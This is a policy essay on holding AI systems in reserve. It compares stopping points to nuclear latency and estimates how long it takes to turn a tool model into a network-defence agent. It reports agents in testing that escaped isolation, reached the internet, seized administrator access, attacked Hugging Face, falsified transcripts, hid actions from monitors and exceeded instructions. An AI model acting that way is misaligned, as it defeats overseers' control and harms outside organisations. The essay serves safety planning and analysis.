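A country that wants nuclear latency can build an enrichment plant and stop short of a warhead. The plant and the warhead are different objects, and different people make them in different places. No such natural break separates a tool model from an agent, so a developer can pass an important point without anyone deciding to. Whoever plans a reserve therefore has to choose a stopping point in advance and say what it rules out.

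### Six places to stop

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company post from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. Most of the options for a reserve fall within the first two stages or before them, so planning one requires a finer scale, with six points.

| Stopping point | Readiness gained | Danger that already exists |
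|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing built, but chips, data and staff kept ready | The slow buying and hiring is over. All the training remains, and nobody knows whether the result will work. | Theft of methods and data. Rivals may suspect a secret training run. |
| 2. A tool model without training to act | A capable model exists. It still needs training for long tasks, scaffolding and permissions. | Theft of the weights. Misuse by anyone who can query it. |
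| 3. An agent trained, then locked away | Only testing, connection to the live network and permission to act remain. | Whatever the agent did during training. Theft of a finished agent. |
| 4. An agent run only inside the developer or a test range | The owner knows how well it works, and operators have practised with it. | Escape from the range, damage to the developer's own systems, and little outside scrutiny. |
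| 5. Release to a small vetted group | Some defenders have used it on real networks. | Misuse or leaks by members of the group, and mistakes on live systems. |
| 6. General fielding | Users need no activation at all. | Misuse and accidents on a large scale. Withdrawal is difficult once people depend on it. |

Even the first stopping point, a reserve of chips, worries some people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a treaty that would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, a standard AI chip, or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A government could hold a larger reserve only if it let inspectors monitor it.

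Stopping at a model that only answers questions is becoming hard, because developers now routinely train their leading models to act. A government could still commission such a model, but it would stay that way only if whoever held it chose not to add scaffolding, the software that lets a model take actions. Scaffolding is ordinary software, so a thief or a less cautious successor could add it.

The table shows the stage at which a developer stops, which is not always the stage at which it ran the greatest risk. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and earns a reward when it passes a check. An agent attempts a task by running code, opening files and using whatever tools it can find, so it has already acted many times before anyone puts it in reserve.

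It also needs testing, because a developer that locks up an agent straight after training doesn't know what the agent can do. Testing means spending some time at the fourth point, so in practice a useful agent at the third point has usually been at the fourth and then moved back.

### Whether danger begins with training or with deployment

The intuitive view is that danger begins with deployment. Stored weights are only a file, and to do harm a system needs access to something worth harming, enough running copies to matter, and time before somebody stops it. A locked system has none of these, though it may have all of them within a day of release. If this view is right, a government that builds an agent and locks it up has spent a lot of money but taken on little danger, and regulators should concentrate on releases.

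Scher and colleagues instead propose a treaty that restricts training. It would leave today's AI in use but ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations involved. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is lower than the training totals they cite for two open-weight models, an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. They set it conservatively because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous capability. Developers don't write a model's behaviour by hand, and they can't inspect its weights to predict how it will act in a situation unlike its training.

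Their main fear is a superintelligent system that permanently escapes human control, a much larger danger than a defensive network agent is likely to pose. Someone planning a modest reserve could reject the treaty and still accept part of the reasoning behind it. If the owner can learn what an agent will do only by running it, the first dangerous act may come during training or testing, before the owner has to decide whether to deploy it.

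Two further arguments support this side. One is that somebody may steal the weights. The other is that a company can use its strongest model internally for months with no outside scrutiny. Customers, journalists and outside researchers find the faults in a released model, and many rules apply only on release. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* accordingly calls for the means to restrict both development and deployment.

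Both sides could agree that harm requires access, scale and time. They disagree about whether a developer can train and test a capable agent without giving it these. The events of 2026 provide some evidence on that question.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI was running it and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, through ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to cut the test environment off from the internet.

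OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training runs in May. According to the company's technical report, on 8 May an agent that could not complete its task tried to reach the internet and failed. On 12 May another left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and such notes grew into a message board that OpenAI had never intended. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission.

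OpenAI's staff saw parts of this several times. An internal team observed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

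Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI didn't investigate its own agents until after another alert on 19 July, and it connected them with the attack on 20 July. That was nine days after the break-in began and about ten weeks after the first note. The incident responders had not understood what the message board meant, although colleagues had seen it.

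METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, all of which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. This is a concern for an owner who relies on test records to decide whether an agent is fit for the reserve.

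The investigation was independent but narrow. The three investigators spent six days on site, took no payment, and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they state that, apart from what they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not cover the training incidents of May and June, so that part of the account relies on what OpenAI reported.

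The damage was limited. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. According to OpenAI, none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

The attack fits the deployment side's account of what harm requires, because the agents had access, large numbers and several days to work. But they had all of these before anyone deployed them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test and let some work for very long periods, and the agents obtained the access themselves. A developer who wants to know whether an agent can handle a serious cyber attack will want to run tests much like these.

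Some of the risk came from avoidable features of the test. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack were among those 198. An agent that cannot succeed honestly and never gives up will look for other ways to pass. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask when a task seems broken or impossible.

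The missing safeguards mattered too. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, sometimes by a hundredfold or more. The company also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitors with this attack in mind.

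Even so, the comparison calls the table's order into question, because an agent tested with its safeguards off may be more likely to do damage in any single run than the same agent used by a customer. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, and copies of it running with reduced safeguards took part in the break-in. General fielding is probably still more dangerous in total, because it involves far more runs and some hostile users. But a government can't assume that keeping an agent inside a test range is the cautious choice.

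### Other incidents, and the pauses

The July attack was the most serious incident of its kind, but there were others. In the same month OpenAI described a model that could work towards a goal for a long time. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their test environment and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, adds that the model spent an hour looking for weaknesses and then posted its results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, although its instructions were to share them on the workplace messaging service Slack.

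Anthropic had trouble in its tests as well. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported at the end of July, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that models, one of them internal, had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest evaluations dated from April, so at least three months passed before the public heard of them. In October, according to Ta Nea, Anthropic described further cases in which models exploited software flaws, submitted real web forms and got round limits on data and tools. Anthropic said the impact was small and involved no customer data or internal systems. It also pointed out that a model can exceed its instructions even though each step looks harmless, which is a problem for anyone supervising a reserve.

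OpenAI's next incident happened in September, during training. A research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began on 20 September, the date the Press Trust of India gave for the incident. If both dates are right, OpenAI acted within a day of this incident, after taking weeks to recognise an earlier problem.

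The September pause was OpenAI's second in two months. After the July attack, it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August that the largest planned run was still on hold. The September pause also covered internal inference, OpenAI's term for running the models itself. OpenAI accepted costs and delays to halt training and internal use, which the deployment argument treats as safe. That decision is better evidence of where OpenAI thinks the danger lies than any of its statements.

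OpenAI resumed training without internet access. Before doing so, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environment. They succeeded in several ways, and the company then made repairs. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This assurance is fairly modest because it doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit.

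The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, had also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They found it in a pilot review earlier in the year and published the results on 22 October. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

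These cases show that training and testing can harm outsiders. They are weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere, because they come from companies that looked for problems and chose to publish what they found. METR has since called for independent investigations of misbehaviour inside AI companies. According to The Decoder, it would want investigators to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and it accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. A state holding a secret reserve would need such scrutiny at least as much as these companies do, but would find it hard to accept.

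### Keeping a locked system locked

Theft is the main danger left once an agent has stopped running. The owner of a stolen warhead loses one weapon and will notice, whereas someone who steals model weights copies them and leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out and cannot get the copy back. The thief can then run as many copies as the available chips allow and train away the model's refusals, as with any open-weight model.

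The more complete the reserved system is, the more a thief gains by stealing it. Someone who steals from a developer at the third stopping point gets an agent that only needs to be tested and connected, without having paid for the research. If the thief then uses it, the owner's restraint will have changed only who used the agent first.

Exposure to theft depends heavily on how the owner uses the system. A locked agent can be stored on a few encrypted drives with no network connection, while an agent in internal use has to be loaded on many machines and accessible to staff. The agents themselves are also possible thieves. Those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, not steal weights, but they gained the kind of administrator access inside OpenAI that a thief would look for.

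It is also hard to lock up every copy of a system. By 23 July, three days after OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down and the weights were locked. On 29 July they found and shut down another checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. OpenAI then moved the checkpoints it knew of to restricted storage, deleted the original copies and began changing the encryption keys. This was a single company responding to an emergency with its executives watching. A ministry that claims to hold a locked agent should be able to list every copy, including unfinished versions and any models derived from them.

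An owner who cannot guarantee that could destroy the weights and keep the recipe, meaning the data, the training code and the notes on what worked. This would return the reserve to the first stopping point, but with the knowledge that the method works. Breakout would then require a whole training run, which would take longer and repeat the risks of training, and thieves could still try to steal the recipe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists securing weights and securing algorithmic secrets as separate research problems, and solving the first would not protect a recipe.

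### Systems that companies have held back

AI companies already withhold finished systems, though none of the known cases began as a defensive reserve. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which puts that model at the fifth stopping point. OpenAI restricted only the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. In August it had early evidence that the model might meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability, the highest level in OpenAI's own safety rules, and it confirmed this on 1 September. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The same weights can therefore be at the fifth point for one function and at the sixth for everything else.

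This is probably the closest existing model for a reserve. The system is running, its operators are familiar with it, and activation would mostly mean extending permission to more users. The weakness is that the restriction consists of refusals and account checks around a system already in wide use, so it has to withstand people who probe it every day. A locked agent doesn't face this problem because it has no users.

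OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because, according to a Reuters report citing the *Wall Street Journal*, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI was still holding the model back in November. This fault would be worse in an emergency, when the model would have wide permissions on a critical network and its operators would have little time to watch it. A system withheld for fear of misuse could serve as a reserve in trusted hands, but planners should not count one that exceeds its authorised scope until somebody has corrected the fault.

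The research model behind the July attack is the clearest example of the third stopping point. This model, too, went into storage because of what it had already done. OpenAI stopped all training and use of it on 25 July and locked up the weights. The company would allow its models back into use only for particular kinds of work, under restrictions and monitoring.

The question has become more pressing since October. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. More than two dozen sources described a debate over whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and keep them for internal use. Some wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter,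 so the article is better evidence that the debate exists than of how most employees feel. According to Ta Nea, the companies have made no formal decision.

A company that kept its best models to itself would be at the fourth stopping point, but it would still be using them. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The same models could do AI research. A rival would find it hard to see this as restraint, because the developer would be using its strongest system to get further ahead while denying it to everyone else.

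"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also reports researchers' warnings that internal testing and use would still carry risks. Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. One option under discussion is to let outsiders use the strongest models only through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics.

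### Latency or a weapon in storage

A latent nuclear state has no weapon and would need time to build one. Applying the same test to AI separates the first two stopping points from the rest.

Stopping at the first point is latency in nearly the full sense. The owner has the ingredients for an autonomous system but must still build it, and anyone who breaks in finds nothing that can act. A country with reactors and engineers but no nuclear weapon is in a similar position.

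A tool model also counts as latency, but only while substantial work separates it from an agent. If the model needs weeks of further training before it can manage long tasks, its owner resembles a threshold state. If an engineer could add scaffolding in an afternoon and get a usable agent, the owner is more like a state with unassembled components, which Levite and Dalton count as past the threshold. To learn which case applies, someone has to time the conversion, or a safe approximation of it, because the model's label doesn't show how much work remains.

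A trained agent kept locked away is closer to a warhead stored apart from its missile. Connecting the agent and authorizing its use take time, perhaps a lot of time on an unfamiliar network, but nobody has to invent or build anything. An agent trained only to repair software is less threatening than one trained to break into it, but the skills overlap, and rivals who can't examine the agent will probably assume the worst.

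The fourth point has no good nuclear counterpart, because some of OpenAI's agents did something like looking for a way out of their containment, which a stored warhead does not do. An agent in regular internal use is more like a weapon in service with a very small force. A closed test range can be safer if it has no internet connection and the developer keeps its monitoring on. The fifth point is deployment to a few users, and the sixth is deployment to many.

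Under this classification, a government with a finished agent in a vault cannot claim the restraint of a state that has built no weapon. It also cannot say, as advocates of virtual arsenals did, that there is nothing to launch by accident. It has to guard the agent as it would guard a weapon and expect rivals to count it as one.

The second point is therefore the furthest a government can go and still call its position latent. A government that needs a faster response than a tool model allows will have to train and test an agent. It can limit the danger by using an offline range, removing impossible tasks, having outsiders check the monitoring and authorizing someone to stop a run at the first alert. OpenAI's staff had the opportunity to stop a run at the first alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack.

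## Measuring the path from a tool model to an autonomous agent

A government that stops at a tool model needs to know how long it would take to turn that model into an agent, because that time determines whether its capability counts as latent. There seems to be no published measurement of this for a leading model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists a closely related problem, how long an actor would need to reach a given level of AI from different starting points, among its open research questions. The available evidence covers separate parts of the conversion, and most of it comes from developers who were trying to build better agents rather than hold capability in reserve.

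### How a question-answering system becomes an agent

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without acting on it. One component would generate theories to explain observed data. The other would take a question and a possible answer, and return the probability that the answer is correct. They say an agent needs intelligence, goals, and affordances, meaning ways to act on the world. Scientist AI would have a great deal of intelligence, no goals and almost no affordances. They think removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI, and they restrict two to be safe.

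They concede that a user could still turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident. The user would repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and scaffolding would carry out the answers. To defend a network, the loop might run like this:

1. The scaffolding describes the state of the network and a goal, such as keeping intruders off the payroll server.
2. It lists some possible actions and asks, for each, how likely a competent defender with that goal would be to take it.
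3. It carries out the likeliest action.
4. It adds the result to the description and starts again.

The scaffolding supplies what the designers left out. The question contains the goal, the software's permissions are the affordances, and the growing description serves as memory. Bengio and colleagues note that suitable scaffolding can also make an ordinary language model pursue goals, even if the model has not been trained to follow instructions.

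As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail: another copy of Scientist AI would estimate the chance that a question or answer leads to harm, and block it if that chance is above some threshold. This could restrain a customer, but anyone who holds the weights can run the model without it. They accept that technical measures are not enough and also call for legislation and treaties.

Nobody has yet built a Scientist AI on the scale of today's leading models, so the concession is about a design. It matters for a reserve because the design is about as far from an agent as anyone has proposed for a capable model, yet turning it into an agent would take little more than ordinary programming. The resulting agent might be poor, however, and making it a good one takes most of the time and money.

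### Scaffolding, tools and a few examples

Evidence from 2023 suggested that a tool model could be turned into an autonomous agent quickly and cheaply. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) surveyed ways of improving a finished model, including tools, scaffolding and better prompts. It compared them by estimating how much more computing power in training would have produced the same improvement. If a model with a web browser does as well as one trained with five times the computing power, the browser's "compute-equivalent gain" is five. Most of the techniques had gains above five, and many had gains above 20.

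Many of the techniques needed fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of data to bring out a particular skill. This typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. For GPT-4, whose training used an estimated $50 million in computing power, those shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. Agent scaffolding needed no further training, but one such agent cost about 80 times as much to run on a coding test as a model that simply answered.

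Davidson and colleagues drew these figures from other people's experiments and consider them all rough. They also left out labour, which is probably the main cost of scaffolding. Setting up tool access inside a test range takes similar work from programmers. Access to a live network also requires its owner's permission, and the wait for that permission is part of activation time.

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that the path is short. Four doctoral students worked with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 78 long tasks in software and research, repeating each task until it succeeded, and kept complete records of what the model did. The researchers then fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on those 78 records. Its score on AgencyBench, a test of long tasks, rose from 45.1 to 73.5 per cent. The same model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from another collection reached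 only 47.8 per cent.

There are several reasons to discount this result for a reserve:

- GLM-4.5 could already act as an agent, as its starting score shows, so the 78 examples did not convert a tool model.
- The examples came from GPT-5 at work. A government that kept only tool models would have to get its demonstrations from somebody else's agent or from people.
- AgencyBench has ten tasks. One of them, a web version of the board game Gomoku, is also the task that the paper prints to illustrate its queries. If the training set included it, some of the improvement was practice for the test.
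- On seven other benchmarks, without command-line tools, the average rose only from 48.7 to 50.0.

Both models did worse on average on those seven benchmarks when they ran inside the command-line environment. The original model's average fell from about 49 to 42, and the fine-tuned version's fell from about 50 to 46. Connecting a model to tools can make it less capable until somebody has adapted the two to work together, and an owner in a hurry might discover this during the emergency.

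### Reinforcement learning and places to practise

Since 2023 developers have moved much more of their spending to the stages of training that follow pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict an enormous quantity of text. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the pretrained model it had used for the previous version, released a few months before. Training after the pretraining stage used more computing power than pretraining itself. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85 per cent of computing power went into additional training and reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues had found fine-tuning costs of under 1 per cent.

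Cursor specialises models for one kind of work, so its shares may be higher than most. But SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all the improvement came from later training. If that is right, a government that stored only a pretrained model would have left out most of that progress. Some of the later training, though, teaches a model to reason before it answers rather than to act, and a government could do that part and still have a tool model.

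It is uncertain whether reinforcement learning's share of training compute will keep growing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share rises with the total budget, while *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that it rises and then falls. The budgets modelled in the first paper stop at 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of the 10²⁴ at which Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs, so it would be unwise to plan a reserve around either result.

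Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the larger of two models and $0.9 million for the smaller, using thousands of chips in a single run. At each step, the larger model trained on about 25,000 attempts at tasks, 16 for each of 1,568 prompts. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the larger model rose from 58.4 to 72.6 and the smaller from 48.7 to 65.7. Xiaomi had already trained both models on records of agents at work, which probably explains much of their starting scores. A pure tool model would start lower and would need that earlier training too.

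A few million dollars is very little for a government, but it covers only the run that worked. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* implies that experiments and failed attempts cost developers more than the final runs do. If the same held for a single project, one with a $2.6 million final run would cost more than $5 million in total. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that reinforcement learning reaches 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed, against 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. An inspector who calculated a rival's breakout time from its number of chips, using the pretraining figure, could therefore underestimate it by a factor of two or more.

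Training an agent also requires environments, each consisting of a task, some software for the agent to act on and an automatic check of the result. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the cost of such environments, and the highest was $11.80 each, for software engineering. At that price, 10,000 of them would cost $118,000. Software is a favourable case, however, because many real programs already come with tests.

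Network defence is harder to practise. A realistic environment would need old machines, badly documented connections, staff who behave realistically, and an intruder who adapts. It would also need a reliable way to tell whether the intruder had gone. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor trained its agent in conditions that closely imitated its real product. A ministry would have to build the equivalent for its own network, and the cost of doing so does not seem to be public. Cursor also uses earlier versions of Composer to set up its environments automatically, but a government that has stopped at a tool model has no earlier agent to do this.

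### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has, a stored tool model is nearly an agent, and somebody may find a way to bring them out with less training. If it adds new abilities, the tool model lacks them and needs a long training run to gain them.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions of them trained further by reinforcement learning, using mathematics, coding and image-based problems. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained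 version after 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made correct answers more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning, and that it narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. Learning from a stronger model's answers did add new abilities.

Most of those problems need one answer and no actions, and Yue and colleagues suggested that training over many turns might work differently. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small model and a search tool. On questions where the second search depends on what the first one finds, the base model solved 77 of 100 at least once in 64 attempts. After reinforcement learning it solved 81, having gained five questions and lost one. Fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same training problems reduced the total to 73. On mathematics without tools, reinforcement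 learning made no difference to the total.

A gain of four percentage points in one small model is weak evidence of new abilities. The drop after fine-tuning may matter more to someone planning a reserve, because it suggests that brief training on examples, which worked so well for Xiao and colleagues, can make a model worse at tasks where each step depends on the last.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. They then compared the next actions of the trained and base versions of a small model in identical situations. The trained version chose the better action only 46.8 per cent of the time in a coding task and 42.8 per cent in FrozenLake, a simple game. Directly after a mistake, these figures rose to 67.3 and 65.7 per cent.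 When both versions continued from the same mistakes in the coding task, the trained version completed it in 38.5 per cent of cases and the base version in 22.9 per cent.

Most of what the agents gained was therefore persistence and the ability to recover from errors. Zhu and colleagues also found that each of the trained agent's actions was fairly ordinary for the base model, but that the base model was very unlikely to produce the whole sequence. This helps settle the dispute. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still holds that training has largely not taken agents beyond the base model's limits, which may be true of single steps. But an ability that appears once in 64 attempts is of little use to a defender who gets only one, so training that makes it dependable matters to the defender however researchers describe that training.

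The benefits also shrank when the agent had few turns, and on some tasks the base model did better. Zhu and colleagues see a particular risk when an action can't be undone, as in finance or databases. Cutting off a hospital's servers during an attack would be similar. Varying the turn limit during training improved their agents' performance across all the limits they tried, so an owner who expects a short crisis should train the agent with short limits.

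### From a first success to a reliable agent

METR measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task they complete with 50 per cent success. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. A 50 per cent success rate is a low standard for unsupervised work on a national network, and METR also calculates a horizon for 80 per cent success.

A simple model gives a sense of the gap. Suppose the agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If its 50 per cent horizon is $h$, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

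$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Setting $S$ to 0.8 gives a task about 0.32 times as long as the 50 per cent horizon. An agent with a ten-hour horizon at 50 per cent would therefore have a horizon of about three and a quarter hours at 80 per cent, and less than nine minutes at 99 per cent. Real agents won't follow this curve exactly, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. But a planner who looks only at the 50 per cent figure will greatly overestimate how long an agent can safely work alone.

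An agent that can recover from mistakes is much more likely to finish a long task. If an agent has a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake at each of 50 steps and cannot recover from any of them, it finishes about 8 per cent of the time. If it learns to recover from half of its mistakes, it finishes about 28 per cent of the time. This is probably why reinforcement learning can raise scores so much without making the typical step any better.

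Someone then has to test the agent's reliability, and a higher standard requires more tests. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time, a tester needs to see 14 successes in a row. To be equally confident that it succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time, the tester needs to see about 300. Copies of the agent can take the tests simultaneously, so the delay comes mainly from writing 300 realistic tasks and starting again after each serious failure.

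The owner also needs enough computing power to run many copies. An owner who has just finished a reinforcement learning run probably has it, because running the agent is a large part of such training. It made up 43.8 per cent of the cost for Xiaomi's larger model. But elaborate scaffolding can quickly use up that capacity. If each agent needs 80 times the computing power of a plain answer, chips that could handle 8,000 simple requests at once would support only 100 agents. Epoch AI notes that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls rapidly over time, so an owner should regularly recalculate how many agents its chips can support.

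### An estimate of breakout time

Suppose a government has a capable tool model, trained staff and about 3,000 chips, and decides to build an agent that can defend a network. The estimate below, in days, ends with a first usable version in a test range. It excludes the time to detect an attack and decide on a response.

| Part of the work | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding and tool access | 1 | 14 | 60 | Assumed. |
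| Training on examples of action | 3 | 14 | 60 | Assumed. The low value relies on a small set of examples, as in *LIMI*; the high value allows for a large extra training stage. |
| Building training environments | 0 | 30 | 120 | Assumed. The measured cost per environment is for software engineering only. |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 18 | 90 | Middle value calculated from Xiaomi's measured spending, with an assumed price and number of chips. High value assumed, with the few months between Cursor's versions as a guide. |
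| Testing and repair | 3 | 21 | 90 | Assumed. |
| Freeing chips to run many copies | 0 | 2 | 30 | Assumed. |
| **Total, one part after another** | **7** | **99** | **450** | |

The 18-day estimate assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour, at which Xiaomi's $2.6 million buys 1.3 million chip-hours, and divides those hours among 3,000 chips. The run would take 27 days with 2,000 chips and nine with 6,000, provided the work divides evenly among them. Much of the rest is guesswork, and readers who disagree with a value can replace it, but some conclusions don't depend much on the exact numbers.

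The three totals describe different agents. The low estimate of a week leaves out reinforcement learning and most of the testing, so the government would have an agent that works some of the time. The middle estimate includes time for the agent to practise and for testers to correct it. The high estimate applies if the government has to build a realistic copy of its network from scratch and some of the training fails. Anyone who quotes a breakout time should therefore also state what the agent can do by then and how often it succeeds.

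Preparing in advance shortens breakout more than buying chips does, because the training run takes only 18 of the 99 days in the middle total and people do most of the rest. Teams working in parallel on the first three parts would cut the total to 71 days. A government that had finished all three in advance would still have only a tool model, a library of examples and an empty practice range, but it would need only 41 more days.

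A drill could replace many of the assumptions with measurements. The government could give its staff a small, low-risk model and time them as they turn it into an agent. The training would cost almost nothing. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* puts a run of 1,000 steps on a model with four billion parameters at about five hours on one H100 chip. The drill would measure how quickly people can write scaffolding, build environments and run tests, but not how a much larger model responds to training. The length of the real training run would therefore remain an estimate until somebody attempted it.

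### Who else can take a short path

If the owner of a tool model can turn it into an autonomous agent quickly enough to use in an emergency, other people with access to the model can do so quickly too. Davidson and colleagues observed in 2023 that few organisations could afford to train a leading model but many could afford to improve one, so developers could not foresee everything that others would do with a model after its release. A thief who copies a government's tool model could likewise improve it without training one from scratch, and so could an employee who connects it to live systems to save time.

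A thief may even need less time than a defender to build a useful agent. A defender needs an agent that works at the first attempt, which takes about three months in the estimate above, but an attacker can manage with a low success rate, as Zhuo and colleagues argued. An agent that succeeds only 5 per cent of the time has a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, as long as the attempts are independent and the target doesn't react. The version available after one week would be good enough for many crimes.

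Public research shortens the path further. Xiaomi has released training environments, checking software, a training framework and a small model to practise on. A government can keep its own environments secret, but this delays a thief only to the extent that they are better than the free ones.

Rivals create a different problem because a cautious owner plans for the longest credible breakout time, while a cautious rival plans for the shortest. With the figures above, the owner would worry that its reserve might take 450 days to build, while the rival would worry about facing an agent within a week. The tool model could therefore alarm the rival even if the owner thought it too slow to rely on. Publishing drill results might narrow the range, but a fast result would alarm the rival, and the rival would learn from a slow one how long it had to attack.

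An owner can try to make the path shorter for itself than for anyone else. It can keep the weights, the examples and the environments in separate places under separate staff, so that one theft doesn't yield all three. It can also focus on things a thief can't easily copy, such as reserved chips, practised teams and legal authority to enter the networks it defends. A detailed replica of its own network would also help, but it would need as much protection as the weights, because an intruder could use it to rehearse an attack.

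Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, which means applying protective measures before a model's tested abilities reach the dangerous level, to allow for later improvements. For a reserve, the owner would guard the tool model according to what a thief could turn it into before anyone noticed the theft. If a theft could go unnoticed for more than a week, the low estimate suggests guarding the model as if it were already an agent.

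## Comparing activation time with the speed of an attack

A reserve is useful only if its owner can get it working before an attack does unacceptable damage. As an inequality, the condition is

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{prepare}} + T_{\text{connect}} < T_{\text{harm}}.$$

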